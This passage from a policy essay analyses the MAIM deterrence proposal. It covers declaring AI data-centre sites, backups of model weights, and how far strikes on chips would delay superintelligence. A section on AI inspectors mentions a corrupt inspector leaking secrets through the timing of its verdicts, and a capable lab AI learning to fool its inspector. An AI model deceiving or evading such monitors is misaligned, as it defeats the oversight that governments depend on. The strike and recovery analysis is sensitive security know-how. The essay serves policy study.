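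Pictures can also show that a company's announcement is wrong. In April 2025 the Emirati developer Khazna said that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. Pictures showed that the foundations weren't finished eighteen days before the announcement, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus site, which had permission for 15. If governments ever exchange declarations about AI sites, outsiders will be able to check parts of those declarations in the same way.

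Pictures don't show the chips, who is renting them or what they are used for. Epoch AI says that deals between AI companies and the cloud firms that house them are often secret, so even a perfect analysis of a building may not identify its user. A government that formally declared the location, size and outline of its largest sites would mostly be confirming what a rival already knew. Declaring the work done inside, which the fourth row of the table covers, would give the rival new information.

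### Missile bases under New START

Rival states have given each other more sensitive information than the locations and layouts of AI sites. Under New START, a 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia shared a database of the locations, numbers and technical characteristics of those weapons, and could check it through exhibitions and on-site inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). Each country therefore had the positions of missile silos it might one day want to destroy.

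They updated the database every six months and notified each other of changes in between. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year. The treaty let either side publish information about its own forces, and the overall totals were open to everyone. But Article VII kept geographic coordinates, site diagrams and the serial numbers of individual weapons from the public unless both governments agreed to release them.

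Some things stayed secret even from the other government. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the owner could cover each one to hide its design. Neither navy had to say where its submarines were on patrol.

The exchange lasted only as long as both governments wanted it. In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation, demanding that the United States stop supporting Ukraine, and halted its data and notifications. The United States then withheld its own, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no negotiations under way to replace it (Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026)). Declarations of AI sites could stop just as suddenly, over a dispute unrelated to AI. A rival could still see the buildings by satellite, but the owner would no longer be telling it what was in them.

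### Design information for the IAEA

States without nuclear weapons give details of their nuclear plants to an international agency instead of to a rival. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, requires a state to supply each plant's location, purpose and capacity, its layout as far as it affects the flow of nuclear material, and the operator's procedures for tracking that material. Inspectors then visit to check that the plant matches the drawings.

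Under the agreement, the agency may ask only for the minimum it needs to do its job. It must protect commercial secrets and, with narrow exceptions, can't pass what it learns to other governments. If a state considers a drawing particularly sensitive, it can ask the inspectors to study it on the state's own premises, so that no copy goes to Vienna. The state remains responsible for guarding the plant against thieves.

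Reading drawings on the premises would suit AI sites well. A rival that wants to know whether a roof is a metre thick needs to see the structural plans once, during construction, and doesn't need a copy that also shows the doors and cable routes. An agency's inspectors could look at the plans and report only the thickness.

The system works less well as a source of warning, as Iran's late declaration of Fordow showed. Declaring a plant also did not protect it from attack. Iran had told the agency about all three of the main sites that Israel and the United States bombed in 2025.

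### The lists of India and Pakistan

On 1 January each year, India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear sites under an agreement not to attack them. They signed it in December 1988 and first exchanged lists in 1992. The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 1988) forbids any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other country's nuclear installations, from power reactors to stores of radioactive material, and requires each country to give the other the latitude and longitude of its own.

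Diplomats hand over the lists at the same time in Islamabad and New Delhi. They did so again in January 2026, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026), though the two countries had fought each other with missiles and drones eight months before.

Neither government publishes the lists, but those from 1999 later became public. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, found that they gave positions only in degrees and minutes. One minute of latitude is nearly two kilometres. Allowing for this and for other deliberate vagueness, Mehmood calculated that a site could be anywhere in a circle three to six kilometres in radius, an area of up to 113 square kilometres. For some sensitive places, the lists named a nearby town. The Federation of American Scientists,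 by contrast, printed the coordinates of AI data centres to a hundredth of a second of arc, or about 30 centimetres.

The lists may also be incomplete. *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) says cautiously that the two countries share "at least a set" of their facilities. Mehmood thinks the agreement allows a state to leave out whatever it likes. That is a generous reading of a text that asks for the location of "its nuclear installations and facilities", but neither government has publicly accused the other of breaking this article. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* notes that the agreement doesn't require the countries to disclose in detail what goes on at the sites.

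These gaps do little harm because the states promise not to attack the sites on the list. A state can leave a site off to keep it secret, but that site then loses the protection. A list of AI sites that rivals might strike would instead give states a reason to leave sites off, since each entry would expose the owner a little more.

Governments could create some of the incentive that India and Pakistan have by using one list for both purposes. If declaring a site as an ordinary commercial one earned it a promise of protection, owners would have a reason to declare most of their sites and accept checks on them. The promise would not cover sites devoted to training and automated research.

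Mehmood also credits the agreement with easing the pressure to defend nuclear sites. In the 1980s both countries rushed to build air defences around these sites and kept them on high alert, but after the agreement they seem to have spent less on them and returned to normal readiness. Similarly, an owner that trusts a rival's promise not to attack its commercial data centres has less reason to put missile batteries beside them, and fewer batteries means fewer false alarms for the rival. Such trust has limits, since in May 1998, just before its own nuclear tests, Pakistan warned India against attacking its nuclear sites, citing intelligence reports of a plan that India denied having.

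### Terrorists with the list

A shared list might leak. Hackers could steal it from a foreign ministry, or the ministry could deliberately give it to a militant group. Some critics of the India-Pakistan agreement also complain that its list gives an aggressor targets for a surprise attack. Mehmood replies that the coordinates are too vague for that.

Vague coordinates would not protect an AI site the size of a small town, and hiding its address is pointless once it is in a public database. Terrorists can already find Colossus 2, but they probably don't know which building matters most, which component would take longest to replace, or when the guards change. A strike planner with large missiles needs almost none of that information. Governments should therefore leave component-level detail off the list entirely, even if they trust each other, because that is the part that would help an attacker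 with only a few drones if the list leaked.

### Civilians nearby

Hendrycks and colleagues call for remote AI sites, following a Cold War principle they name "city avoidance", by which missile planners put silos far from large towns.

Companies haven't followed this advice consistently. The largest site in Epoch AI's database is in a city of about 600,000 people, and others are beside Atlanta and on the edge of Columbus, Ohio. Many new sites cluster near power lines and fibre networks in the Midwest and South, and only some of these are in open country. The sites are also getting so big that it is hard to keep them away from people. Meta's planned Hyperion campus in Louisiana would cover an area almost as large as Manhattan, and a site that size has its own workforce and traffic.

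A strike on a power plant or substation that a data centre shares with a town would also black out the town's homes and hospitals. A declaration could reduce this risk by showing which electrical equipment serves only the data centre. The local utility in Memphis has already published a satellite picture marking two of the substations that supply xAI's first site there.

A promise never to strike data centres near cities, meant to protect civilians, would reward owners for building their most alarming projects in cities. In 1994 and 1998, India proposed extending its non-attack agreement with Pakistan to cities and economic centres, and Pakistan refused both times. Pakistan's conventional forces are weaker than India's, so it relies partly on the threat to such targets to deter an invasion. A state that is behind in AI might likewise reject a rule that put its rival's best labs out of reach.

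It would be better to require new training centres to be built in remote places. Training doesn't have to happen near users, but some services work better there, so companies could put the two in different places without losing much. A rival could then more easily tell them apart from outside. But nobody will move the existing gigawatt sites, and the only ways to limit civilian harm there are to choose targets carefully and give people enough warning to leave.

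### Sites missing from the list

A government that has to declare its AI sites may put its most important project at an undeclared one. Epoch AI gives a wide margin for its coverage, so there might be a lot of room to hide such a project, at least from public sources. It also warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power.

A list can't prevent hidden sites, but it makes finding one more significant. Without a list, an undeclared data centre is one of hundreds of buildings that companies haven't announced. If both governments have promised to declare every AI site above a certain power, a missing site is itself evidence of bad faith. The discovery of Fordow damaged Iran's case in much the same way. The threshold should be low enough to cover the sites that matter and high enough for satellites to check, which at present means tens of megawatts.

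Owners could also hide capacity inside a declared site. Suppose a site's computers can draw 1,000 megawatts, but the owner declares 750. An outside estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.4 could fall anywhere from about 710 to 1,400 megawatts, so it might not expose the false figure. To check more precisely, the rival would need a meter on the power line or someone inside the site.

### Inspectors that report only a verdict

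Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could do the inspecting, an idea they call speculative but increasingly plausible. Installed at the lab, it would read the code and the commands that researchers send to the machines, then issue a short report or a simple verdict on whether the project keeps to its declared limits. A human inspector would leave remembering some of that material, but the lab can keep the AI in the building and erase it afterwards.

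A daily yes-or-no verdict comes to 365 bits a year, or about 46 bytes, well within the strictest limit on outgoing data that RAND proposes. A corrupt inspector couldn't smuggle out a model this way, but could still leak a small secret, such as a short password, over a few months by choosing when to give a false answer. Reporting once a month, at a fixed time, would make that much slower.

Getting both sides to trust the inspector is harder. If the owner builds it, the rival will suspect that it always answers yes, but if the rival builds it, the owner is letting a foreign program read everything that matters. They could build it together from a model whose weights both have examined, but nobody can yet examine a large model well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. The owner might also show the inspector false records or only some of the machines, and a very capable AI under development at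 the lab might learn to fool it.

If the inspector answered only "no", the rival would learn that something was wrong but not what, and the owner would say the inspector had made a mistake. Before installing the inspector, the governments would have to agree on what follows that answer, such as a second check by a different system and then a visit by people from both countries. No government should bomb anything based on such a verdict until the inspectors have a record of being right.

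### What to share, and with whom

The precedents suggest sorting information by who receives it rather than publishing or hiding all of it. The suggested split below applies to training and research sites above the agreed size.

- **Everyone** could know the general location of each site, its approximate power and the security standard it follows. Most of this is public already.
- **The rival government** would get exact coordinates, the outline of each building, the power supply to within a few per cent, and planned extensions. It would also learn the permitted use of each building, in broad categories such as training or customer services. As under New START, the owner would update this every six months and report changes at once, and neither side would publish the other's data.
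- **Inspectors on the premises** could read the structural drawings of roofs and foundations, count chips, and check computing records by means of an AI or otherwise. They would take away only their conclusions, as the IAEA can with sensitive drawings.
- **Nobody outside the lab and its own government** would get the layout of the secure rooms, guard rotas, alarm positions, network plans, the names of staff with access to the weights, or the list of suppliers whose parts a spy might tamper with.

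The declaration of a building's permitted use is the only item that gives a foreign thief real help, because it would tell a state with a spy to place which campus to target. But that state's analysts could probably have guessed this from the size of the site and the job advertisements, and SL5 is supposed to withstand an attacker who has had years to find out far more. The owner can reduce the risk by declaring what a building may be used for without saying which model is in it or in which room.

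Companies would resist some of this. A cloud firm doesn't want competitors to know who rents its data halls, and listing a site's use as "training" next to its power figure reveals a good deal about the customer's plans. The government could collect the details in confidence and leave tenants' names out of what it publishes. A rival state deciding whether to worry about a gigawatt of automated research needs to know that the site exists and where it is, but can find out later who is using it.

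## Spare copies of the weights

A rival could know where every AI site is, have missiles that reach all of them, and still fail to destroy a model. A strike wrecks chips and buildings, but the model survives if its owner has a copy of the weights somewhere else.

People trying to prevent theft want few copies of the weights. RAND warns that a lab with excellent security can still have its weights stolen if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. A government that wants AI sites to stay open to attack also wants few copies, so that the owner loses the model as well as the machines in a strike. The two aims do conflict over air gaps and vetting.

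The owner also wants to avoid losing the model to a fire, a software fault or a bomb. Companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing such models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, tells organisations to plan for disaster recovery and use backups that nobody can alter, especially for log data. It also tells them to plan for deleting models and keys irretrievably, which gets harder with every backup.

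Accidents alone don't justify keeping many copies. Suppose that each storage site has a 2% chance per year of losing its copy to thieves and a 1% chance of losing it to an accident, and that the sites are independent. Adding a second copy raises the risk of theft from 2% to about 4% but cuts the risk of losing every copy by accident from 1% to 0.01%. Ten copies would raise the risk of theft to about 18% and give almost no further protection against accidents. These figures are invented, but with any similar figures, an owner who fears only accidents should stop at two or three copies.

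In a war, however, an attacker chooses which sites to hit and can hit several on the same day. An owner who fears a superpower therefore has a reason to keep more copies in secret places, and those copies are the ones that would weaken MAIM.

### What the security standards allow

No published security standard limits a lab to one copy of its weights. The table lists each rule and what it would mean for a lab whose main site had been destroyed.

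| Standard | Copies allowed | Recovery after a strike on the main site |
|---|---|---|
| RAND SL2 | Any number, on protected servers | Likely, perhaps from a copy nobody was tracking |
| RAND SL3 | A small number of central stores | Depends on whether the stores are in different buildings |
| RAND SL4 | Several, each in its own protected setup | Likely if one setup was elsewhere |
| RAND SL5 | Several, on isolated networks or in tamper-proof modules | Possible if the surviving copy's key also survived |
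| Draft SL5 Standard | Several enclaves, each within one facility | Likely if the lab had built a second enclave |

At SL3, a lab fixes the number of copies of the weights in advance. It might have one for training, one for research and one for serving customers. Several people, including a senior executive such as the security chief, must approve each new copy of the full weights, for example when the lab wants to open a new data centre.

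At SL4, RAND wants isolated storage, but also wants the lab to match FedRAMP High, the strictest US government baseline for unclassified cloud services. That baseline requires backups at a second site. Its drafters had ordinary government data in mind, but a lab that applied it to weights would have a copy some distance from the main building.

At SL5, a full copy of the weights can leave the isolated network only inside one of RAND's tamper-proof modules, not on an ordinary disk. RAND leaves open whether one module may pass the weights to another, so it isn't settled how a lab would make an off-site backup.

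Thiergart and colleagues apply their one-facility rule to each Weight Enclave, not to the lab as a whole, so a lab could have matching enclaves in Iowa and Texas. The draft lists availability as a goal, but none of its ten control families covers contingency planning, the family that contains the backup rules in the US government catalogue behind the draft. The complete standard is supposed to build on baselines that include those rules, so a later version may well require a second copy.

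A surviving copy is useful only if its key survives too. At SL4, once suitable chips are available, the hardware generates the key internally and never releases it, so a disk from that machine can't be read anywhere else. At SL5, the lab cannot recover a lost key. If the only key was in the bombed building, nobody can decrypt the copy in the vault. A careful lab would give each spare copy its own key, kept at the same site as the copy, and RAND's rules don't forbid this.

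### One disk after the strike

Suppose missiles have destroyed all of a lab's data centres, but one disk survives in a bank vault and the lab still has the key. The disk holds a one-terabyte model, which is 500 billion weights at two bytes each. According to RAND, anyone who has the weights needs only chips and the model's architecture to use them. The architecture is the plan of how the weights fit together, and it is short enough for engineers to remember.

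An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips can hold the weights. Sixteen chips, or two standard servers, leave room for the calculations. Loading the model over a ten-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes. The two servers draw about as much electricity as a dozen homes, and many universities have better servers. The model could be running again on the day of the strike.

A lab couldn't do much work on 16 chips, though. Two servers might run 50 AI researchers at once, but that figure is a guess. At that rate, a lab that wants 100,000 of them needs 32,000 chips and about 32 megawatts. To restore its AI workforce, the lab would need a building full of chips as well as the disk holding its model.

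#### Resuming a training run

To continue an unfinished training run, the lab needs the weights, the more precise copy of each weight that training software stores, and the running averages that guide the next adjustment. In a common setup, all this comes to about 14 bytes per weight, or seven terabytes for this model. The lab also needs the training data. RAND reports a rumour that the data for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, exceeded ten terabytes. Everything would fit on a few large disks that could be carried in a backpack.

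Engineers regularly save copies of the weights during a training run because chips often fail. In MIRI's essay on MAIM, David Abecassis expects developers to return to these copies after sabotage, even if they notice the damage late. A lab can recover from a saboteur who corrupts a run if it has a copy from before the damage, even in the same building, but to recover from a missile it needs a recent copy in a different building.

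Say the lab had planned to train on 100,000 chips for 90 days, and the missiles hit on day 60. A version saved that day survives. The time needed to finish depends on how many similar chips the lab can find:

| Chips available | Continuing from the saved version | Starting again |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 25 years |
| 20,000 | 150 days | 450 days |
| 100,000 | 30 days | 90 days |

Renting the chips, connecting them and testing the system would add weeks or months. The saved version cuts the remaining work by two-thirds in every row because the run was two-thirds finished. But with or without the saved version, the project is effectively over if the lab has 1,000 chips and recovers within months if it has 100,000.

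Chips may not be hard to find. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that attacks would stop a project, partly because training could move to other facilities. The three largest sites in Epoch AI's database have only about a fifth of the listed power. The other sites are spread over several countries and busy with other work, but a government could take over those on its own territory.

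Rules against theft would make spare copies harder to use. At SL3, RAND bars outside services from accessing the weights, so a lab that obeyed the rule couldn't load its model onto most rented machines. After an attack, its government would probably tell it to ignore the rule. The weights would then be on poorly protected servers while the rival's spies were searching for them.

The saved version also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computation needed for training falls by two-thirds each year, the draft treaty's rate, a lab that waited 18 months for new buildings could do a fresh run with about a fifth of the original computation. Finishing the old run with the old methods would take a third. The lab might do better to start again, unless having no chips for experiments had slowed progress.

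### What a cap would add

No government or researcher seems to have proposed a cap on backups. Hendrycks and colleagues want understandings about fortification, not backups. Hendrycks and Khoja later listed MAIM's main measures, which include agreed escalation ladders, data centre inspections and ways to verify where chips are, but no limit on copies. A comment defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states might agree to centralise their computing power, which would concentrate the chips but not necessarily the weights. Labs that limit copies do so to prevent theft.

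A working cap on copies would make some attacks more effective. If a rival destroyed a lab's only copy, the lab would have to train the model again before using it. That would hurt most if the model was doing the research, because the lab would lose its AI researchers along with their computers. A rival might also need fewer strikes, because the lab would have no backup to restart from. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists whether repeated sabotage is viable as an open question, and the answer matters more if labs have backups.

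But the owner could evade the cap by copying the weights just before a strike lands. A non-nuclear cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would take 11 hours to cover 10,000 kilometres, while copying a terabyte takes minutes. An attacker should warn staff to leave the building, but the warning also gives them time to take a disk with them. To prevent that, the attacker would have to strike without warning and kill more people.

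A cap would also make crises more dangerous. A government whose most valuable model existed in one building would worry about every unexplained aircraft, and its rival would know that one successful strike could erase the model. The government would be under pressure to use the model before losing it. With a backup, it could wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

### Counting copies or counting chips

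A one-terabyte memory card is smaller than a fingernail. It gives off no heat, needs no power line and can stay in a drawer for years. An encrypted copy of the weights looks like any other encrypted file, so an inspector who found the card couldn't tell what was on it without the key. To confirm that no spare copy existed, inspectors would have to search everywhere in the country that a card could be kept.

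They would also have to agree on what counts as a copy:

- A compressed version would have to count, and perhaps part of a model too, since RAND thinks that a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities in some designs.
- Developers save many versions of a model during training, and each later version adapted to a special task contains most of what the original learned.
- Cloud storage services commonly keep each file in several buildings automatically, so a single file in the lab's account may be three physical copies.
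- A model that serves customers is loaded into the memory of chips in many data centres at once.
- RAND suggests that labs plant fake copies to catch intruders.

A cap could therefore apply only to models that companies haven't released to customers, which are also the ones they most want to keep secret.

Theft security offers a partial check on spare copies. If inspectors could confirm that a lab's output limit had been in force since the start of training, they would know that no full copy had left over the network. Inspectors at the doors could also watch for disks. But the owner runs the building, and its own security staff could help someone carry one out. This would only have to succeed once, and later inspections could not undo it.

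Governments could instead try to control the keys, letting the owner keep any number of encrypted copies as long as the only key was in a building that the rival could strike. But a typical key is 32 bytes, short enough to write on a slip of paper. Hardware that never releases its key would prevent this, but someone could still have an unencrypted copy from before the hardware was installed.

Chips are much easier to count. The disk in the example costs a few hundred dollars at most, while 32,000 H100s would cost around a billion dollars and need a substation. Satellites would easily find a site that draws 32 megawatts. A limit on chips also works against every copy of the weights, including stolen ones and ones inspectors don't know about. The red lines on chips that MIRI prefers would do the same.

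A limit on chips has a gap too, because nobody would find 16 chips in a basement. A government could secretly run its model on them, putting a few dozen AI researchers to work. Their progress would be slow, but a cap on copies wouldn't stop it either.

For a government that wants strikes to stay effective, a standby data centre matters more than a spare disk because it can bring back the whole project. An owner might build a second site, keep its chips idle or doing minor work, and load the model there within an hour of losing the first. Such a site is visible from space. The reach test suggested earlier for judging fortifications could cover it by requiring that a rival be able to disable both sites with a small number of weapons, and the owner could then keep as many disks as it liked.

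### Copies with allies, cloud firms and escrow agents

A copy in an allied country would be hard for a rival to destroy, since the rival would have to attack a second state. But it would also give spies another target, and the lab wouldn't control its security. If anyone builds RAND's tamper-proof modules, an ally could use them to run the model without being able to extract it.

Two developers have had model weights leak after deliberately sharing them with outsiders. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online. In 2024 a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

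Most labs have to rely on cloud firms, which own many of the data centres. At SL4, RAND calls for at least a separate room for the lab's hardware and a clear rule that third parties never get access to the weights. A cloud firm could still provide a room in another city for a backup, as long as the lab controlled the key. If the firm's data centres are in several countries, a rival can't assume that destroying the lab's own buildings will destroy the model.

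Escrow means leaving something with a third party, who releases it only under agreed conditions. Software companies do this with their code so that customers can still maintain the software if the company fails. A lab could leave an encrypted copy of its weights with an escrow agent and split the key between two other holders. It would pick a random number of the same length as the key, give that number to one holder, and give the other the key minus that number. The holders could recover the key by adding their numbers together, but neither could learn anything about it alone.

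The choice of holders determines what the backup protects against. If the lab and an ally hold the halves, the copy is available after a war as well as a fire. If the lab and the rival government hold them, the lab can recover from a fire with the rival's consent but can't recover from the rival's attack. In theory, that would give the lab a backup against accidents without weakening MAIM. Nobody seems to have proposed this, and the rival couldn't rely on it because the lab might have an undeclared copy. It would mainly suit two governments that already trusted each other's declarations and didn't want an accident to look like sabotage.

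### Models that anyone can download

Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can limit the number of copies, and RAND sees no further value in securing particular copies. An American strike on a Chinese company that publishes its models would destroy its chips and perhaps its unfinished work, but every model it had released would still be on computers around the world.

Published models also limit how far a strike can set a lab back. A lab that lost every copy of its own model could download the best public one, perhaps a competitor's, and continue training from there. The *International AI Safety Report* says that closed models are on average more capable than open ones, so the lab would lose something, but no more than its lead over the public models. If that lead was a few months, capping backups would be a lot of trouble for a small effect.

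An owner allowed only one copy might threaten to publish the model if a rival attacked. The owner could easily prepare by posting an encrypted copy on public servers, then release the key if attacked. A rival that feared public release as much as Hendrycks and colleagues do might hold back. But if the owner carried out the threat, it would give up its lead and hand the model to terrorists as well as to the rival.

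## Whether leaving labs exposed is sound policy

The case for leaving labs exposed depends on four assumptions: that a strike would do enough damage to matter even if the weights survive elsewhere, that a government would order one, that fear of a strike would restrain its rival, and that the world would be more dangerous if everyone fortified their labs instead. Critics have challenged all four.

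### How much time a strike buys

A 2026 computer model estimates how long attacks on chips would delay superintelligence in the United States or China. Its author received feedback from people on both sides of the MAIM debate, including Khoja and David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the amount of calculation a developer can do multiplied by how efficiently its methods use it. An idea that halves the calculation needed for a given result doubles effective compute without adding a chip. The author had to supply four things:

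- the effective compute needed for a given AI, such as one that outperforms human AI researchers, or a superintelligence
- each country's stock of chips over time, based on a forecast of world supply and Epoch AI's data on existing sites
- how fast methods improve, which depends partly on having chips for experiments
- the attack: what share of the chips it destroys, whether it includes chip factories, whether it continues, and whether the victim pools its surviving chips

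The delay is how much later the country reaches the target because of the attack.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres | 50 to 90% of existing chips, at the largest sites | Little delay |
| Minimal, supply chain | The leading chip factories | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only for early attacks |
| Medium | Data centres and factories together | A similar peak, but later attacks still work |
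| Maximal | Both, then 90% of new chips every month | Much longer delays |

Data centres alone make poor targets because countries are adding chips so quickly. As a simplified example, suppose a country's stock of chips doubles every year and an attacker destroys 90% of it on 1 January. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, the country regains its original stock by early December. It reaches four times that stock only three and a half months later than it would have without the attack.

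Chip factories make better targets because ten or fewer plants make and package the most advanced chips, and destroying them would probably remove over 90% of new supply for years. But by the time a rival's model becomes powerful enough to give a government a reason to attack, the rival already has most of the chips it needs. The most important factories are in Taiwan, so hardening American data centres would not protect them.

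No modelled scenario produced a delay of more than three years from an attack in the last year before superintelligence. Even a shorter delay would require strikes on several dozen targets, and a single site might have several halls or power connections to hit separately. An agreement that keeps each site open to attack therefore doesn't ensure that a rival could strike the whole national programme. The model's author considers a Chinese first strike on American AI almost infeasible, since China would have more targets to hit and fewer ways to reach them. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr counts hundreds of AI-related targets in each country and doubts that either could hit the other's without nuclear weapons.

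The victim can also pool its surviving chips. In the model, the government gives its leading lab 90% of those chips and of all later ones, and the lab uses them only for research. A lab that owned a fifth of the country's chips before the strike and spent 63% of their capacity on research would have been using about 13% of the national total for research. If the strike destroys 90% of the country's chips, pooling leaves the lab with 9% of the original total. If it destroys only half, the lab has 45%, more than three times what it used for research before.

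The one-fifth share is invented, but the model gives similar results. Pooling chips after a medium strike nearly makes up for the lost computing power. If a Chinese blockade of Taiwan led the American government to pool chips, the leading American lab could end up with more computing power than if China had done nothing. A government that had already pooled its chips before the attack could not make up its losses this way.

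The delays are short mainly because of two assumptions. The first is that the victim keeps building data centres at the planned pace, though the author admits that an attack would scare off private investors and insurers, so the state might have to pay. The second is that AI improves its own methods fast enough to make up for many of the lost chips. If either assumption is wrong, strikes would cause longer delays.

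The model also favors the attacker by taking the share of chips destroyed as given, without estimating whether the missiles would get through. It covers only attacks on computing power, leaving out cyberattacks that spoil a training run, attacks on staff and economic pressure. Its author thinks these might still deter a rival, but says that nobody knows how well they would work.

MAIM may only need to delay superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will do so for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. *Against racing to AGI*, which prefers deterrence to a race, also expects deterrence to slow AI down without stopping it permanently.

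How much a delay matters depends mostly on the size of the leader's advantage. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote. A two-year setback would more than erase that lead, so a strike could prevent one country's dominance without preventing superintelligence. But the victim would probably strike back at the attacker's data centres. If each side lost 90% of its chips, the ratio between them would not change, and the country with fewer chips would have gained only time.

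The time gained by a strike might not be useful, either. The model's author expects the victim to move its research into hardened sites under military or intelligence oversight and concentrate on AI that could defeat the attacker. Those would be bad conditions for safety research, which is one of the main reasons to want a delay.

### Who would give the order

Governments currently treat training an AI model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Wildeford and Delaney think this difference alone may stop leaders from carrying out a strike. By contrast, they say, a government can see a nuclear attack coming, can usually trace it and already expects to respond. They add that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

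*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also says it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But it notes that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that states might do so again if they saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage. They would be most likely to take that risk if the rival's AI were clearly in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The willingness to strike therefore depends on good evidence, which Arnold doubts spies can supply.

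Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change with strategic conditions, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also point out that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little reason to study a rival's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them, because that is their job even when the stakes are low. This argument is convincing for spying and hacking, but it applies less to missile strikes, which only a head of government could order.

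Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected in 2025 that a threat to sabotage AI development is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that pursuing total dominance is the aggression and that sabotage is self-defence. A neutral judge might agree, but an American president deciding how to respond to a burning data centre in Iowa would be listening to Americans, most of whom would probably see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack on a private company.

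The president could also promise in advance to retaliate for an attack, and no rule about roofs or air defences would prevent that. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American alternative to MAIM that combines hardened sites, secrecy about progress and a promise of massive retaliation for any attack. A comment defending MAIM under their article calls that promise "effective hardening", since it can protect a thin-roofed building as well as concrete would.

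Some attacks would be less bold than a missile strike. Delaney suggests that China could secretly hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, damage a site's grid connection or even blow up a data centre. Cutting the power would work even against a lab with SL5 security. Delaney's more drastic options are assassinating leading researchers, firing conventional missiles and setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the United States. If China used its long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, Americans could mistake them for nuclear ones.

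Neither government seems to have said that it would attack a rival's AI project or that its own should stay vulnerable. Mazarr sees no sign that either is thinking this way. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. According to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the argument for MAIM as an example of hype from the AI sector.

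This is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that MAIM already describes the world. Governments' views could change quickly after an alarming advance, and they may be preparing attacks in secret, but secret plans don't deter rivals who don't know about them.

### Whether the threat would restrain a rival

In MIRI's essay, Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The table pairs Abecassis's doubts with replies from Hendrycks and Khoja, some of which were written to other critics who made the same point.

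| Condition | Abecassis's doubt | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reach the goal without crossing the red line | Ordinary progress, such as better programming, also brings AI closer to doing research | Fully automated research is the most plausible route to dominance |
| Rivals can see someone cross it | They would need inspections first | Spying can start the process, and inspections can follow |
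| Rivals can state the line clearly | AI's share of research grows gradually | Vague lines also deter, and talks can sharpen them |
| Rivals can do the damage | Sabotage only delays a project | Labs and chip supply are very vulnerable today |
| Rivals are willing to do it | Open attacks risk serious escalation | Norms will shift as officials grasp the danger |
| The threatened cost exceeds the prize | The prize may be world dominance | The threat is useful even if the rival goes ahead |
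| The rival weighs costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may make leaders reckless | No state is likely to bid for dominance at any cost |

The cost of defying the threat is the hardest of these for MAIM. Rehman and colleagues argued that a government that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed by a rival. If so, the threat gives a government little reason to halt.

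The two losses are not quite equal, though. A government that gives up automated research keeps its data centres and can go on selling AI services, while a government that is bombed loses them. Let L be the value of what a strike would destroy, V the value of dominance, and p the chance of achieving it despite the strikes. Going ahead pays on average if:

pV > (1 − p)L

If strikes only delay the project and p is still 50%, L would have to be at least as large as V to deter it. No rival can reach that level by threatening data centres alone. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion without the algebra, arguing that MAIM would probably have to include punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and that punishment is more likely to lead to a wider war.

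Abecassis accepts that a cautious government might turn down a gamble with good odds because losing would be so damaging or might start a war. This may be the best reason to think that MAIM could work. But another government facing the same uncertainty might decide it has to win the race.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat is useful even against a rival that ignores it, because the rival has to spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research. A threat aimed only at the riskiest methods may also push the rival towards safer ones. The second point is stronger, because a government that can get most of AI's economic benefits without automated research has less to gain from pursuing it. The first point fits badly with the rest of MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja count a rival's spending on fortification as a gain, while Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree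 not to fortify.

The threat could also make a rival hurry. Mazarr points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks may be able to prevent the attack. The more a state fears a strike, the more reason it has to finish early, possibly by cutting safety tests.

### If both sides fortified

Hendrycks and Khoja expect an opaque, heavily hardened race to cause panic and uncontrolled escalation. Mazarr would accept hardening as part of a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. Under this strategy, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also hide, disperse, harden and actively defend parts of its AI infrastructure, and keep its AI from falling far behind.

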